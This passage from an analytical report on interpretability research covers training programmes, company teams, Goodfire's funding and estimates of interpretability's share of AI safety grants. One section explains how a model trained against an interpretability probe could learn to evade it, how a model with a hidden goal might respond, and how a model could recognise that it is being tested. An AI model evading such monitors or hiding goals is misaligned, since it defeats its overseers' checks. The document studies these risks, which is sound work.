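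MATS could make a fairer comparison by following the applicants who barely got a place and those who barely missed one. In 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The two groups should start out similar, so a large difference in their later careers would be decent evidence that the programme caused it. Even then, a job at a safety organisation wouldn't show that someone was doing useful research. One MATS organiser found it plausible that between one and five scholars in a cohort produced most of its impact, in which case average outcomes would tell funders little about what their money achieved.

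### Was interpretability simply the easiest way in?

Interpretability may have attracted so many newcomers because it is easy to start. A beginner can study a small public model with little computing power, and the main software is free. Olah noted in 2021 that even a starter project is likely to turn up something interesting.

During the interpretability week of ARENA's course, participants reproduce results from well-known papers using TransformerLens, a free library for examining a model's activations. They also practise training probes, steering models and using sparse autoencoders. Some exercises use toy models with a single layer. In the May and June 2026 course, participants' average self-rated confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10 during that week. Several said that they or others had finished only about half of the material, so confidence may have grown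 faster than skill.

Cheap projects also suited the programmes. Kairos used to keep SPAR's costs per participant low, including spending on computing, so that it could take more people. A part-time student could study a small model on that kind of budget much more easily than train a large one. Kairos now wants to stop holding these costs down, which may widen the choice of projects.

Nanda expected applicants to produce results early. For winter 2023–24, he asked them to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. He then put candidates through an exploration phase, with a month of remote training and a research sprint, before deciding whom to take. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that in summer 2025 he helped 8 to 10 people who got no further than this phase write papers based on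 their sprint projects. A newcomer could have a paper in progress before most programmes would have assigned a mentor. Scholars needed publications most, and at the end of the winter programme over 60% of them still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

But low cost alone doesn't explain why newcomers choose interpretability, because evaluations are also cheap to start. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model and test it without learning how it works inside. If newcomers simply took the easiest route, more of them should have preferred evaluations. ARENA's surveys from the May and June 2026 course allow a rough check of this.

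| ARENA unit | Weeks participants thought they would need to learn it alone | Number naming it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1 |

Participants thought evaluations would be by far the quickest subject to learn alone, but almost none chose it as their favourite unit. The January course had similar results. Participants estimated 1.6 weeks to learn evaluations and 3.2 weeks for interpretability, but only 4 preferred the evaluations unit, compared with 15 for interpretability. Liking a week of exercises is different from choosing a career, though, and beginners may find a subject rewarding sooner even if it takes longer to master.

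Participants' complaints suggest that the quality of the exercises better explains interpretability's appeal. They found the evaluation exercises less polished and said they gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. In interpretability, they could switch off part of a model and see at once whether its output changed. Good exercises and quick feedback make even a difficult subject enjoyable, and interpretability had enthusiastic researchers who had spent years writing exercises.

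The timing also suggests that low costs were not the whole explanation. Small models and free software were still available in 2025, yet interpretability's share at MATS had fallen by more than half since the winter of 2023–24. Part of what had changed was MATS's selection of mentors. Low entry costs let many newcomers work on interpretability, but the number who did so depended heavily on how many places the programmes offered.

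### Did the programmes train too many specialists?

MATS accepted part of this criticism when it called mechanistic interpretability over-represented. If the share of scholars working on interpretability matched its 37% share of talks, MATS trained about 23 people in it in one winter, or nearly 5% of the field by MATS's own estimate. Each of them could have spent those months learning to do evaluations or control research instead. Nearly all the mentors surveyed said that an additional scholar would take time from their own projects.

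The usual reply is that the skills transfer, because someone who has spent three months on interpretability has also learned to run experiments on language models, handle large amounts of data and write up results. This argument is even stronger for ARENA's graduates, who spent only one week of their course on interpretability and also studied evaluations and reinforcement learning.

Several later careers are consistent with this reply. Nadeau did interpretability research before he became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Conmy now lists control and alignment training as well as interpretability among his subjects at MATS. In 2025 he supervised a project that trained models to keep secrets and then compared black-box and white-box ways of extracting them. Nanda's scholars that summer studied written reasoning and tried to stop models from noticing that they were being tested. Both kinds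 of work are useful to people who run evaluations.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. They concern successful people whom the programmes tend to mention. The shift away from interpretability projects at MATS happened mostly because new scholars arrived to work on new topics, which doesn't show that the earlier specialists moved on. When MATS asked alumni about their plans in 2024, many of those who intended to stay in research were still interested in mechanistic interpretability.

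The skills also transfer imperfectly. In the 2026 analysis of its selection process, MATS found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills when ranking applicants, while mentors in control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills such as communication. Someone whom an interpretability mentor chose for strong mathematics may therefore have been a less obvious choice for control work, and three more months of practice in a speciality would not necessarily have closed that gap.

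In April 2026 Kairos argued that AI safety now had a greater shortage of generalists, who can start and run projects, than of researchers. MATS has since launched a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Interpretability researchers may do well in these jobs, but three months of studying activations is an indirect way to prepare for them.

MATS probably trained more interpretability specialists in 2023–24 than it would have if equally good mentors and applicants had been available in every subject. They weren't, and MATS corrected the imbalance within two years. Whether the extra training was wasted depends on what those specialists did next. MATS is well placed to find out, since it knows which mentor each scholar worked with and by late 2024 was tracing where each alumnus had ended up. It could publish the two side by side, with the number of people it failed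 to trace.

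## Research teams inside companies and investment in start-ups

Some graduates of the training programmes go on to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which all have their own interpretability teams. None of the three appears to publish what its team costs. Start-up funding is easier to track because start-ups often announce how much they have raised. Goodfire, apparently the best-funded start-up specialising in interpretability, raised more than $200 million between 2024 and early 2026.

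### What the three teams disclose

In a job notice, Anthropic describes interpretability as one of its "core research bets on AI safety" and says that understanding a model's mechanisms is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. It was hiring engineers and scientists at the time, but not managers. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 and planned to spend part of it on mechanistic interpretability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. One percent would have been $35 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy awarded across all four directions of its 2021 call, but the real share could be much smaller or larger.

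Anthropic's research pages list 35 posts by the interpretability team and 50 by the alignment team. This shows that interpretability is a substantial part of the company's research, but the counts are a poor guide to staff numbers, because a paper can take anything from a few weeks of one person's work to months of work by many people.

OpenAI still had an interpretability team after it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. The team belongs to the Safety Systems group, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability*. Its leader, Dan Mossing, is a former neuroscientist who favours simple, practical methods for making models safer, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Dan Mossing*. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes more ambitious work, in which the team trained new models designed to be easier to understand.

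Tom McGrath, who founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 and became Goodfire's chief scientist. By December 2025 the team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering, partly because of weak results, to problems where it could measure progress on current models. Nanda (2025) says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this broader scope includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. The team's headcount would therefore overstate how many people still work on mechanistic interpretability.

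None of the three companies regularly publishes how many people work on interpretability. Author lists are a poor substitute because they can include outside collaborators and omit engineers who built the tools. Staff also move between the teams, as Arthur Conmy did when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, so adding up names from different years would count some people twice.

### What a team might cost

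The annual cost of a team is roughly

cost = people × cost per person + compute

A job-board copy of OpenAI's listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* advertises a salary of $310,000 to $460,000 a year. The full cost of a researcher is probably higher, since employers also pay for benefits and offices, and often give staff shares.

Salaries for a hypothetical team of ten researchers would total between $3.1 million and $4.6 million. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, each AI chip the team used around the clock would cost $17,520 a year.

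| Chips in use all year (assumed) | Compute | Salaries and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.8 million | $4.9 million to $6.4 million |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | $20.6 million to $22.1 million |
| 10,000 | $175.2 million | $178.3 million to $179.8 million |

Salaries make up about two-thirds of a team's budget if it uses 100 chips, but less than 3% if it uses 10,000, in which case doubling the number of researchers would hardly change the total. Even a reliable headcount would therefore leave the budget uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

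Compute use depends heavily on the method. A team that trains probes on activations from an existing model may need few chips. OpenAI's more readable models, whose circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, have most of their weights set to zero, and researchers have to train them from scratch. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the team calls these models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading commercial model directly in this way.

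A company also has to consider what else it could do with the chips. If an interpretability project delays the training of a commercial model, the delay may cost the company much more than renting the same chips would.

### What companies can fund that grants cannot

A grant can pay for salaries and rented chips, but it doesn't give researchers access to the activations of a model whose owner keeps them private. Researchers inside a company can study the model its customers use. They can also compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see when a behaviour first appeared, and then look for its source in the training data. If they find it, they may be able to persuade colleagues to change the next training run.

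Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested required access to the model's internals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better in this research than more complex methods. A university team could try the same experiment on a public model, but would learn about Claude only indirectly.

The companies have made some of their tools public. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open-weight Gemma models, and Anthropic released software for tracing circuits. Goodfire open-sourced the sparse autoencoders it trained on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. These releases save outside researchers a lot of computing. They also make the companies' preferred methods the cheapest to use, so a student with a small budget may choose sparse autoencoders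 mainly because someone else has paid to train them.

Model size is becoming less of a barrier to outside researchers. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. An outside group with enough money can therefore study very large models, as long as the weights are public.

### Goodfire's three rounds

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at a recruiting start-up, founded Goodfire with McGrath in June 2024. According to a profile of the company by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, Ho had argued in a forum post six months earlier that for-profit companies could grow much faster than nonprofits and bring new money into safety. He also thought that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would become well placed to work on long-term ones.

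Goodfire raised three rounds of funding quickly. The table draws on the launch notice for the first round, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* for the second, and a press release for the third (Goodfire, 2026).

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures | Not disclosed |
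| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing | Not disclosed |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt | $1.25 billion |

Goodfire's three announced rounds add up to $207 million. *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* (Torrence, for Bloomberg) gives a total of $209 million, so Goodfire may have received a small investment it did not announce.

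Venture money seems to be concentrated in this one company. Contrary Research describes a rival, Tilde, which had raised $8 million by about August 2025. The closest philanthropic sum is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, but Resolution has a broad alignment programme and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect the money back.

Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, or 2% of the Series A, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, whose article *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises reporting by The Information. Anthropic's percentage stake in the company can't be calculated without the valuation. Goodfire was already one of the first investments of a fund that Anthropic and Menlo Ventures lead together. Menlo Ventures reports in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that the Series A was Anthropic's first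 direct investment in another company. Amodei's public endorsement probably helped Goodfire more than the money did.

Eric Schmidt invested in the Series B shortly before Schmidt Sciences opened its interpretability pilot, so he has a financial interest in a company that could benefit from the research his philanthropy funds. There is no evidence that this interest affected any grant, though the pilot's awards are not yet public.

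### What the investors are buying

Goodfire's first product, Ember, gave developers access to features inside open-weight models. A developer could search for a feature such as "conciseness" and use it to steer the model. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) for a small Llama model and $1.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. It limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute.

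Under those terms, a customer that used the larger model continuously at the rate limit would process about 26.3 billion tokens a year and pay about $50,000. Goodfire would need 1,000 such customers to earn $50 million a year, so investors are very unlikely to have based its $1.25 billion valuation on sales at these prices.

By early 2026, Goodfire was selling a platform for examining models, changing how they learn and monitoring them in use, as described in its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire works closely with a few partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Arc Institute, a biological research nonprofit. It also offers an AI agent called Silico that plans and runs interpretability experiments, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

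Investors have mostly described a business opportunity. Glein, Tu and Sirenko explain DFJ Growth's investment by citing a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease and efficient model tuning in financial services. Lightspeed called Goodfire's tools a basic component of AI development. Neither argument for investing depends on interpretability catching deceptive models better than black-box methods do. Venture investment is therefore weak evidence that interpretability improves safety, even though Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

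### Does commercial work help safety?

Goodfire's best argument is that a tool for finding ordinary faults can find dangerous ones too. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt "off". Goodfire thinks better debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace this vague impression to specific changes in the model and fix them. That's plausible, but OpenAI released the model despite the testers' warning, and a more precise warning helps only if the company is willing to delay a release because of it.

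Scientific work may also improve interpretability methods by making their results easier to check. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, Arc Institute's DNA model, and found features that matched known structures such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Biologists have already mapped many of these structures, so researchers can check whether a feature corresponds to one. Checking whether a feature represents a chatbot's intention to deceive is much harder. But a DNA model has no incentive to hide information, so success with Evo 2 doesn't show that the methods would work on a model that does.

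Customers' priorities may still pull research away from the most serious risks. A bank will notice if its model invents facts, and will pay to stop it. It has less reason to pay for a tool that looks for models that behave well until an unusual opportunity to misbehave arises, because it may never notice such a model. Philanthropic money is most useful for problems that customers overlook.

Goodfire also competes for a small group of experienced researchers. It has hired Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, and Lee Sharkey, lead author of the 2025 review of open problems, along with staff from Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. If these people would otherwise have worked on safety, Goodfire's $207 million adds less to the field than it appears to. But Goodfire does basic research, and some of its staff might otherwise have left the field for better-paid jobs.

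### Goodfire and Transluce inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand why its AI systems had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 reports that a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The companies reached no deal because Goodfire's leaders thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

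This supports part of Ho's argument, since a safety problem had created demand for what his company sells. It doesn't show that the tools would have prevented the breaches. Goodfire's independence is probably also better for safety, because other developers might have lost access to its tools if OpenAI had bought the company.

In November OpenAI instead brought in Goodfire as one of four "embedded assessors", outside groups that get access to its internal systems. Another was Transluce, the nonprofit that Jacob Steinhardt co-founded. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that the two have rather different tasks.

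| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit company | Nonprofit |
| Task | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Main use of the results | OpenAI's researchers use them to improve safety | They could reveal gaps in the tests OpenAI relies on |
| Limits on publication | Will publish some findings as the work progresses | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

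The blogger thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find and fix faults. The work could still make a model safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent evaluation of that model. Transluce's task is closer to an audit, though its first assessment lasts only six weeks. Transluce plans a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

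Transluce is harder to compare with Goodfire financially because it is a nonprofit. Its donors receive no shares, so their gifts do not set a valuation, and a nonprofit's income is usually harder to track than a venture round. As a nonprofit, Transluce is not under pressure to turn an assessment into a sale, but it still depends on OpenAI for access, as Goodfire does.

Some researchers thought OpenAI had offered too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. But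 assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data if they need them for their work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's 2023 grants did not offer outside researchers comparable access.

### Training a model with the tools meant to check it

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns, a plan it calls "intentional design". McGrath describes the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In his example, a model trained on mathematics problems solved in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire would like the model to learn the mathematics without the pirate speech.

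Training computes a gradient, which indicates how changes inside the model would affect its error on an example. To see which features the example would affect, Goodfire scores each feature *i* over the *T* tokens of the text:

score of feature i = (1/T) × Σ aᵢ(t) (vᵢ · g(t))

Here *aᵢ(t)* is how active the feature is at token *t*, *vᵢ* is the direction that represents it, and *g(t)* is the gradient with respect to the activations. A score far from zero means that the example pushes strongly on that feature. The pirate text has high-magnitude scores for features for mathematics and pirate speech, but also for unrelated ones such as starting a sentence with "So".

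Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same behaviour another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, at least for fairly simple behaviours.

Critics object that safety researchers need interpretability as an independent test, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it, as Christiano warned in 2021. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises this objection to Goodfire's plan, warning that training against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* worries mainly about Goodfire selling such methods to leading AI companies.

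The post's author defends the research as a normal part of safety work that several other groups have done, and thinks it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps. But the author doesn't claim to know whether using it on the most advanced models would be good overall. So the two sides disagree less about small experiments than about selling the results before anyone knows how they affect the detectors.

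Goodfire has some evidence that the problem is avoidable. It reports halving a language model's hallucinations (made-up false statements) by using a probe to supply the rewards in training. The probe reads a copy of the model whose weights are frozen, so the model in training has to change what it writes to earn a better reward and can't just alter its own activations to evade the probe. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect from the frozen copy. But Goodfire found that the probe continued to detect hallucinations when it read the newly trained model, which critics would not have expected.

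This is encouraging, but the finding is the company's own and concerns a fault that models are unlikely to conceal. A model with a hidden goal might respond differently. McGrath accepts that there is a tension, and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That works only if the techniques fail in different ways. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples could easily miss the same cases, so training against one might also make the other ineffective.

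Goodfire could test this by giving a model a known hidden goal, using its methods to remove the goal, and asking a separate team to look for traces with tools not used in the training. It has the money and staff, but it also has a commercial reason to avoid publishing a bad result, so it would be better for a funder with no stake in the company to pay for the test.

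## How large interpretability's share was

Goodfire has raised more than $200 million and Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution $160 million, but whether interpretability took a large share of AI safety funding also depends on the total. Estimates of that share vary a lot depending on which grants are counted.

### One formula, several answers

Suppose *gᵢ* is the size of technical safety grant *i*, and *fᵢ* is the fraction of it that pays for interpretability. Interpretability's share is then

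share = Σ fᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ

where both sums run over all technical safety grants. Funders publish most of the amounts but hardly ever the fractions, so anyone calculating a share has to choose the fractions.

In the strictest count, *fᵢ*, the fraction of a grant counted as interpretability funding, is 1 if the grant's title or stated purpose names interpretability as the work funded, and 0 otherwise. A broader count adds part of the general support for organisations with several lines of research. The broadest also adds training places, in proportion to how many participants study interpretability. Training grants must then be added to the denominator as well as the numerator, because funders often keep them in a separate budget.

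Interpretability's share depends heavily on what counts as interpretability and what counts as technical work, even in a short list of grants. Open Philanthropy listed 25 grants from around early 2025. Judging by their titles, 13 of those with published amounts paid for technical research, benchmarks or technical training, totalling $5.6 million. None is explicitly for interpretability, so the share is zero on a strict count. But $1.56 million went to Timaeus, whose work on how training shapes a model's behaviour is a borderline case, and counting that grant in full raises the share to 28%. The list also includes $7.7 million for Epoch AI and MIT, mostly to study trends in AI. Counting that as technical work too lowers the share from 28% to 12%.

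### Evaluations took two-thirds of the money in 2024

In October 2024 a forum writer sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by subject, excluding policy grants. The technical grants for 2024 totaled $28 million, and 68% of that was for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants were connected with a single call for language-model benchmarks.

That left about $9 million for interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and everything else. If interpretability had received all of it, its share would have been 32%. Its share must have been lower, because the other subjects also received grants.

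Funding outside evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a total drop of 83%. The projection is roughly ten months of grants scaled up to twelve.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The 2024 figure was probably too low because the database would not yet have included the most recent grants. Open Philanthropy also recorded the full value of multi-year grants in the year it awarded them, so the annual totals fluctuate. In 2021, for example, it gave one Berkeley centre $11 million to cover five years. According to a later compilation, Open Philanthropy put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, but nothing shows how the extra $22 million was divided.

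Still, there was probably a real slowdown. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up" in 2025.

A few grants from these years name interpretability. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research and gave the nonprofit FAR.AI $100,000 for a project recorded in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research*. In September 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger. The two 2023 grants make up 6% of that year's money outside evaluations, and Geiger's is 8% of the $9 million for 2024. These are minimum shares, because there may well be other interpretability grants.

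If the pattern is right, interpretability funding fell by nearly three-quarters, while its share of the money outside evaluations stayed about as small as before. This looks more like a general fall in funding, with growth only in benchmarks, than a judgement against interpretability.

Geiger's grant is 2.6% of the full $28 million. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten grants from July to October 2024, seven of them technical by title. Geiger's grant is 14% of the money in those seven, and four benchmark grants make up 73%. With so few grants, one award can make interpretability look either neglected or reasonably well funded.

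### What a grant's name leaves out

The forum writer sorted most grants by name alone and warned of errors. Some interpretability work must have gone uncounted, since a grant for a professor's laboratory or a nonprofit's general support can include it without mentioning it in the title. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme of regrants funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One regrant, which the title of the grant to FAR.AI would not reveal, went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people.

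Relying on grant names can also make the count too high. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* records $230,000 for research, particularly on "model agnostic" interpretability. Such methods are meant to work on any model, and many are black-box. The $100,000 FAR.AI project aimed to design a more readable type of network rather than explain existing ones. Part of Geiger's grant was for course materials and a mentorship programme. A careful count would include only part of some of these grants.

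Counting every grant whose description contains the word "interpretability" would cause a bigger error. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, all of which would be counted, though the description mentions interpretability as one of three fields that MATS covers. Longterm Wiki also marks this entry as having failed its check against the source, so the amount may be wrong.

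Filtering by programme can also miss grants. Open Philanthropy filed two grants under capacity building rather than its AI programme: the MATS grant and a small grant for an online course, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the AI programme changed its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025, so a search covering dates before and after the change needs both names.

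By about May 2025 Open Philanthropy had made just over 320 grants in its AI programme, worth more than $450 million. One person could read the purpose of every grant in a few days, estimate the fraction of each that went to interpretability, and publish the estimates so that others could dispute particular entries instead of the total.

### The count for 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants, according to MATS, which hosts the team's trainee grantmakers. That is several times either figure for 2024.

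The table below applies the three versions of the share to individual grant records from 2025. The strict count includes a grant only if its title or purpose names interpretability as the work funded. Only one record qualifies, a grant of $743,500 for research led by Christopher Potts, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. The broader count adds all of the Timaeus money and a fifth of the $28.7 million in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The fifth is an assumption, as that grant pays for fellowships and a governance team as well as a larger technical research team. The broadest count also adds a fifth of the grants to MATS and ARENA, because roughly a fifth of MATS projects and of ARENA's course dealt with interpretability.

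| What counts as interpretability | Interpretability money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that name it | $0.7 million | $150 million | 0.5% |
| Also Timaeus and a fifth of FAR.AI's grant | $8.0 million | $150 million | 5.4% |
| Also a fifth of the MATS and ARENA grants | $13.0 million | $174.7 million | 7.4% |

The percentage in the middle row depends heavily on the assumption about how much of FAR.AI's grant went to interpretability. It would be 1.5% if none did and 11% if half did.

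A more serious weakness is that the count is partial and almost certainly misses awards from Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research. Even if, generously, a third of the planned $40 million went to interpretability and none of it is already in the table, the middle row would rise only to about 14%. Reaching 20% on named grants alone would take another $29 million in that year, or about 39 grants the size of Stanford's. That is possible, but that much money would probably have left more of a trace.

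The 2026 estimate depends almost entirely on how much of Resolution's grant counts as interpretability. If one of its five research areas counts, a fifth of the $108 million in firm money would be $21.6 million, or 29 times the Stanford grant. The amount could be anywhere from zero to $108 million, depending on how much of the firm money is counted.

In 2017, a single $30 million grant to OpenAI distorted the yearly figures by making up more than two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety. To avoid a similar distortion, interpretability's share for 2026 is best shown both with and without Resolution.

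### Adding the other funders

Other philanthropies could have funded what Open Philanthropy didn't. Their annual totals are hard to compare because some funders report technical research, some report all AI safety, and others report everything they give.

| Funder and what the figure covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | $62.1 million without evaluations | $43.4 million without evaluations | $28 million by October | Over $150 million |
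| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $18.1 million | $42.3 million | $24.0 million | $34.9 million |
| FTX Future Fund, AI safety | $19 million to $32 million | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The FTX Future Fund depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and shut down when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The lower figure for the fund covers grants to named recipients, and the higher figure is an estimate. Recipients had to return some of the money, so even the lower figure may overstate what researchers could spend.

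A digest of AI safety funders, compiled on a forum in 2026, covers 2025 funding for policy and field-building as well as technical research. Its figures vary widely in quality.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | Sum of public grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Statement by a member of staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | Announced grants |
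| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | The forum's page about the funder |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Announced programme |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | Guess, from $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 grants on a public platform |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | Guess, with no recent payout report |
| Total | $554 million | |

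The two guesses come to only $13 million, so removing them changes little. Double counting matters more, because Longview mostly advises other donors, Manifund hosts other people's grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund has received a lot of its money from Open Philanthropy. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools several donors' money and makes some of its grants through Manifund. Leaving out all four gives $475 million, but that removes too much, since Longview's donors may appear nowhere else in the table. The true total on these figures is therefore between $475 million and $554 million.

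Coefficient Giving accounts for between 72% and 84% of safety grant money, so interpretability's share depends mostly on that one funder's choices. The other funders would have needed to favour interpretability very heavily to change the overall result.

There is no sign that interpretability received a large share of these funders' money. Two of Schmidt Sciences' original 27 safety projects clearly counted as interpretability. The companies' AI Safety Fund leaned towards evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum lists projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity and a black-box monitor for scheming. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI, but no breakdown by research subject is available.

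Even the overall total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, about as much as the digest finds for 2025, by which time Coefficient Giving had greatly increased its spending. Coefficient Giving must have used a broader definition or counted funders that the digest leaves out. A larger total would make interpretability's share smaller unless much of the extra money went to interpretability.

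The digest's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, but they are too speculative to use in calculating interpretability's share. The $350 million forecast for Longview doubles the half-year growth of a total on its website, and the $250 million forecast for the OpenAI Foundation extrapolates from $130 million in announced grants. Government money is also hard to include, because ministers announce budgets that agencies may take years to spend. America's National Science Foundation put $20 million into a safety programme for 2023 and 2024, but Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it, so adding the two funders' totals would count that $5 million twice.

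### People and papers

Interpretability had a much larger share of the people than of the grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and puts each organisation in one category. Adding up the active organisations gives the following totals.

| Category | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
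| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Everything else | 110 | 18% |

In these figures, interpretability was the largest speciality apart from a catch-all category. The numbers are rough because the analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what they called an intuitive guess.

Giving each organisation a single category distorts interpretability's share in both directions. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has a large alignment team. None of Google DeepMind's 30 or OpenAI's 15 are counted, although both companies have interpretability teams. If only half of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability, the share would fall to 17%. If all 40 did, and so did a third of the safety staff at the other two companies, it would rise to 23%.

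The total could also be too low. One commenter noticed that the analyst had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of researchers might be 50% to 100% higher. If none of the uncounted researchers worked on interpretability, its share could be as low as 10%. But some of them probably did, particularly in universities, where the count covers only a few laboratories.

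Paper counts show a similar pattern. A 2026 compilation of the field's history searched for preprints on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, and separately for safety papers of all kinds.

| Year | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
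| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The ratio only approximates interpretability's share, because the two searches used different terms and the broader one might miss some interpretability papers. It still shows that interpretability grew roughly as fast as the rest of the field. Interpretability papers increased more than ninefold in four years, while safety papers as a whole increased about elevenfold.

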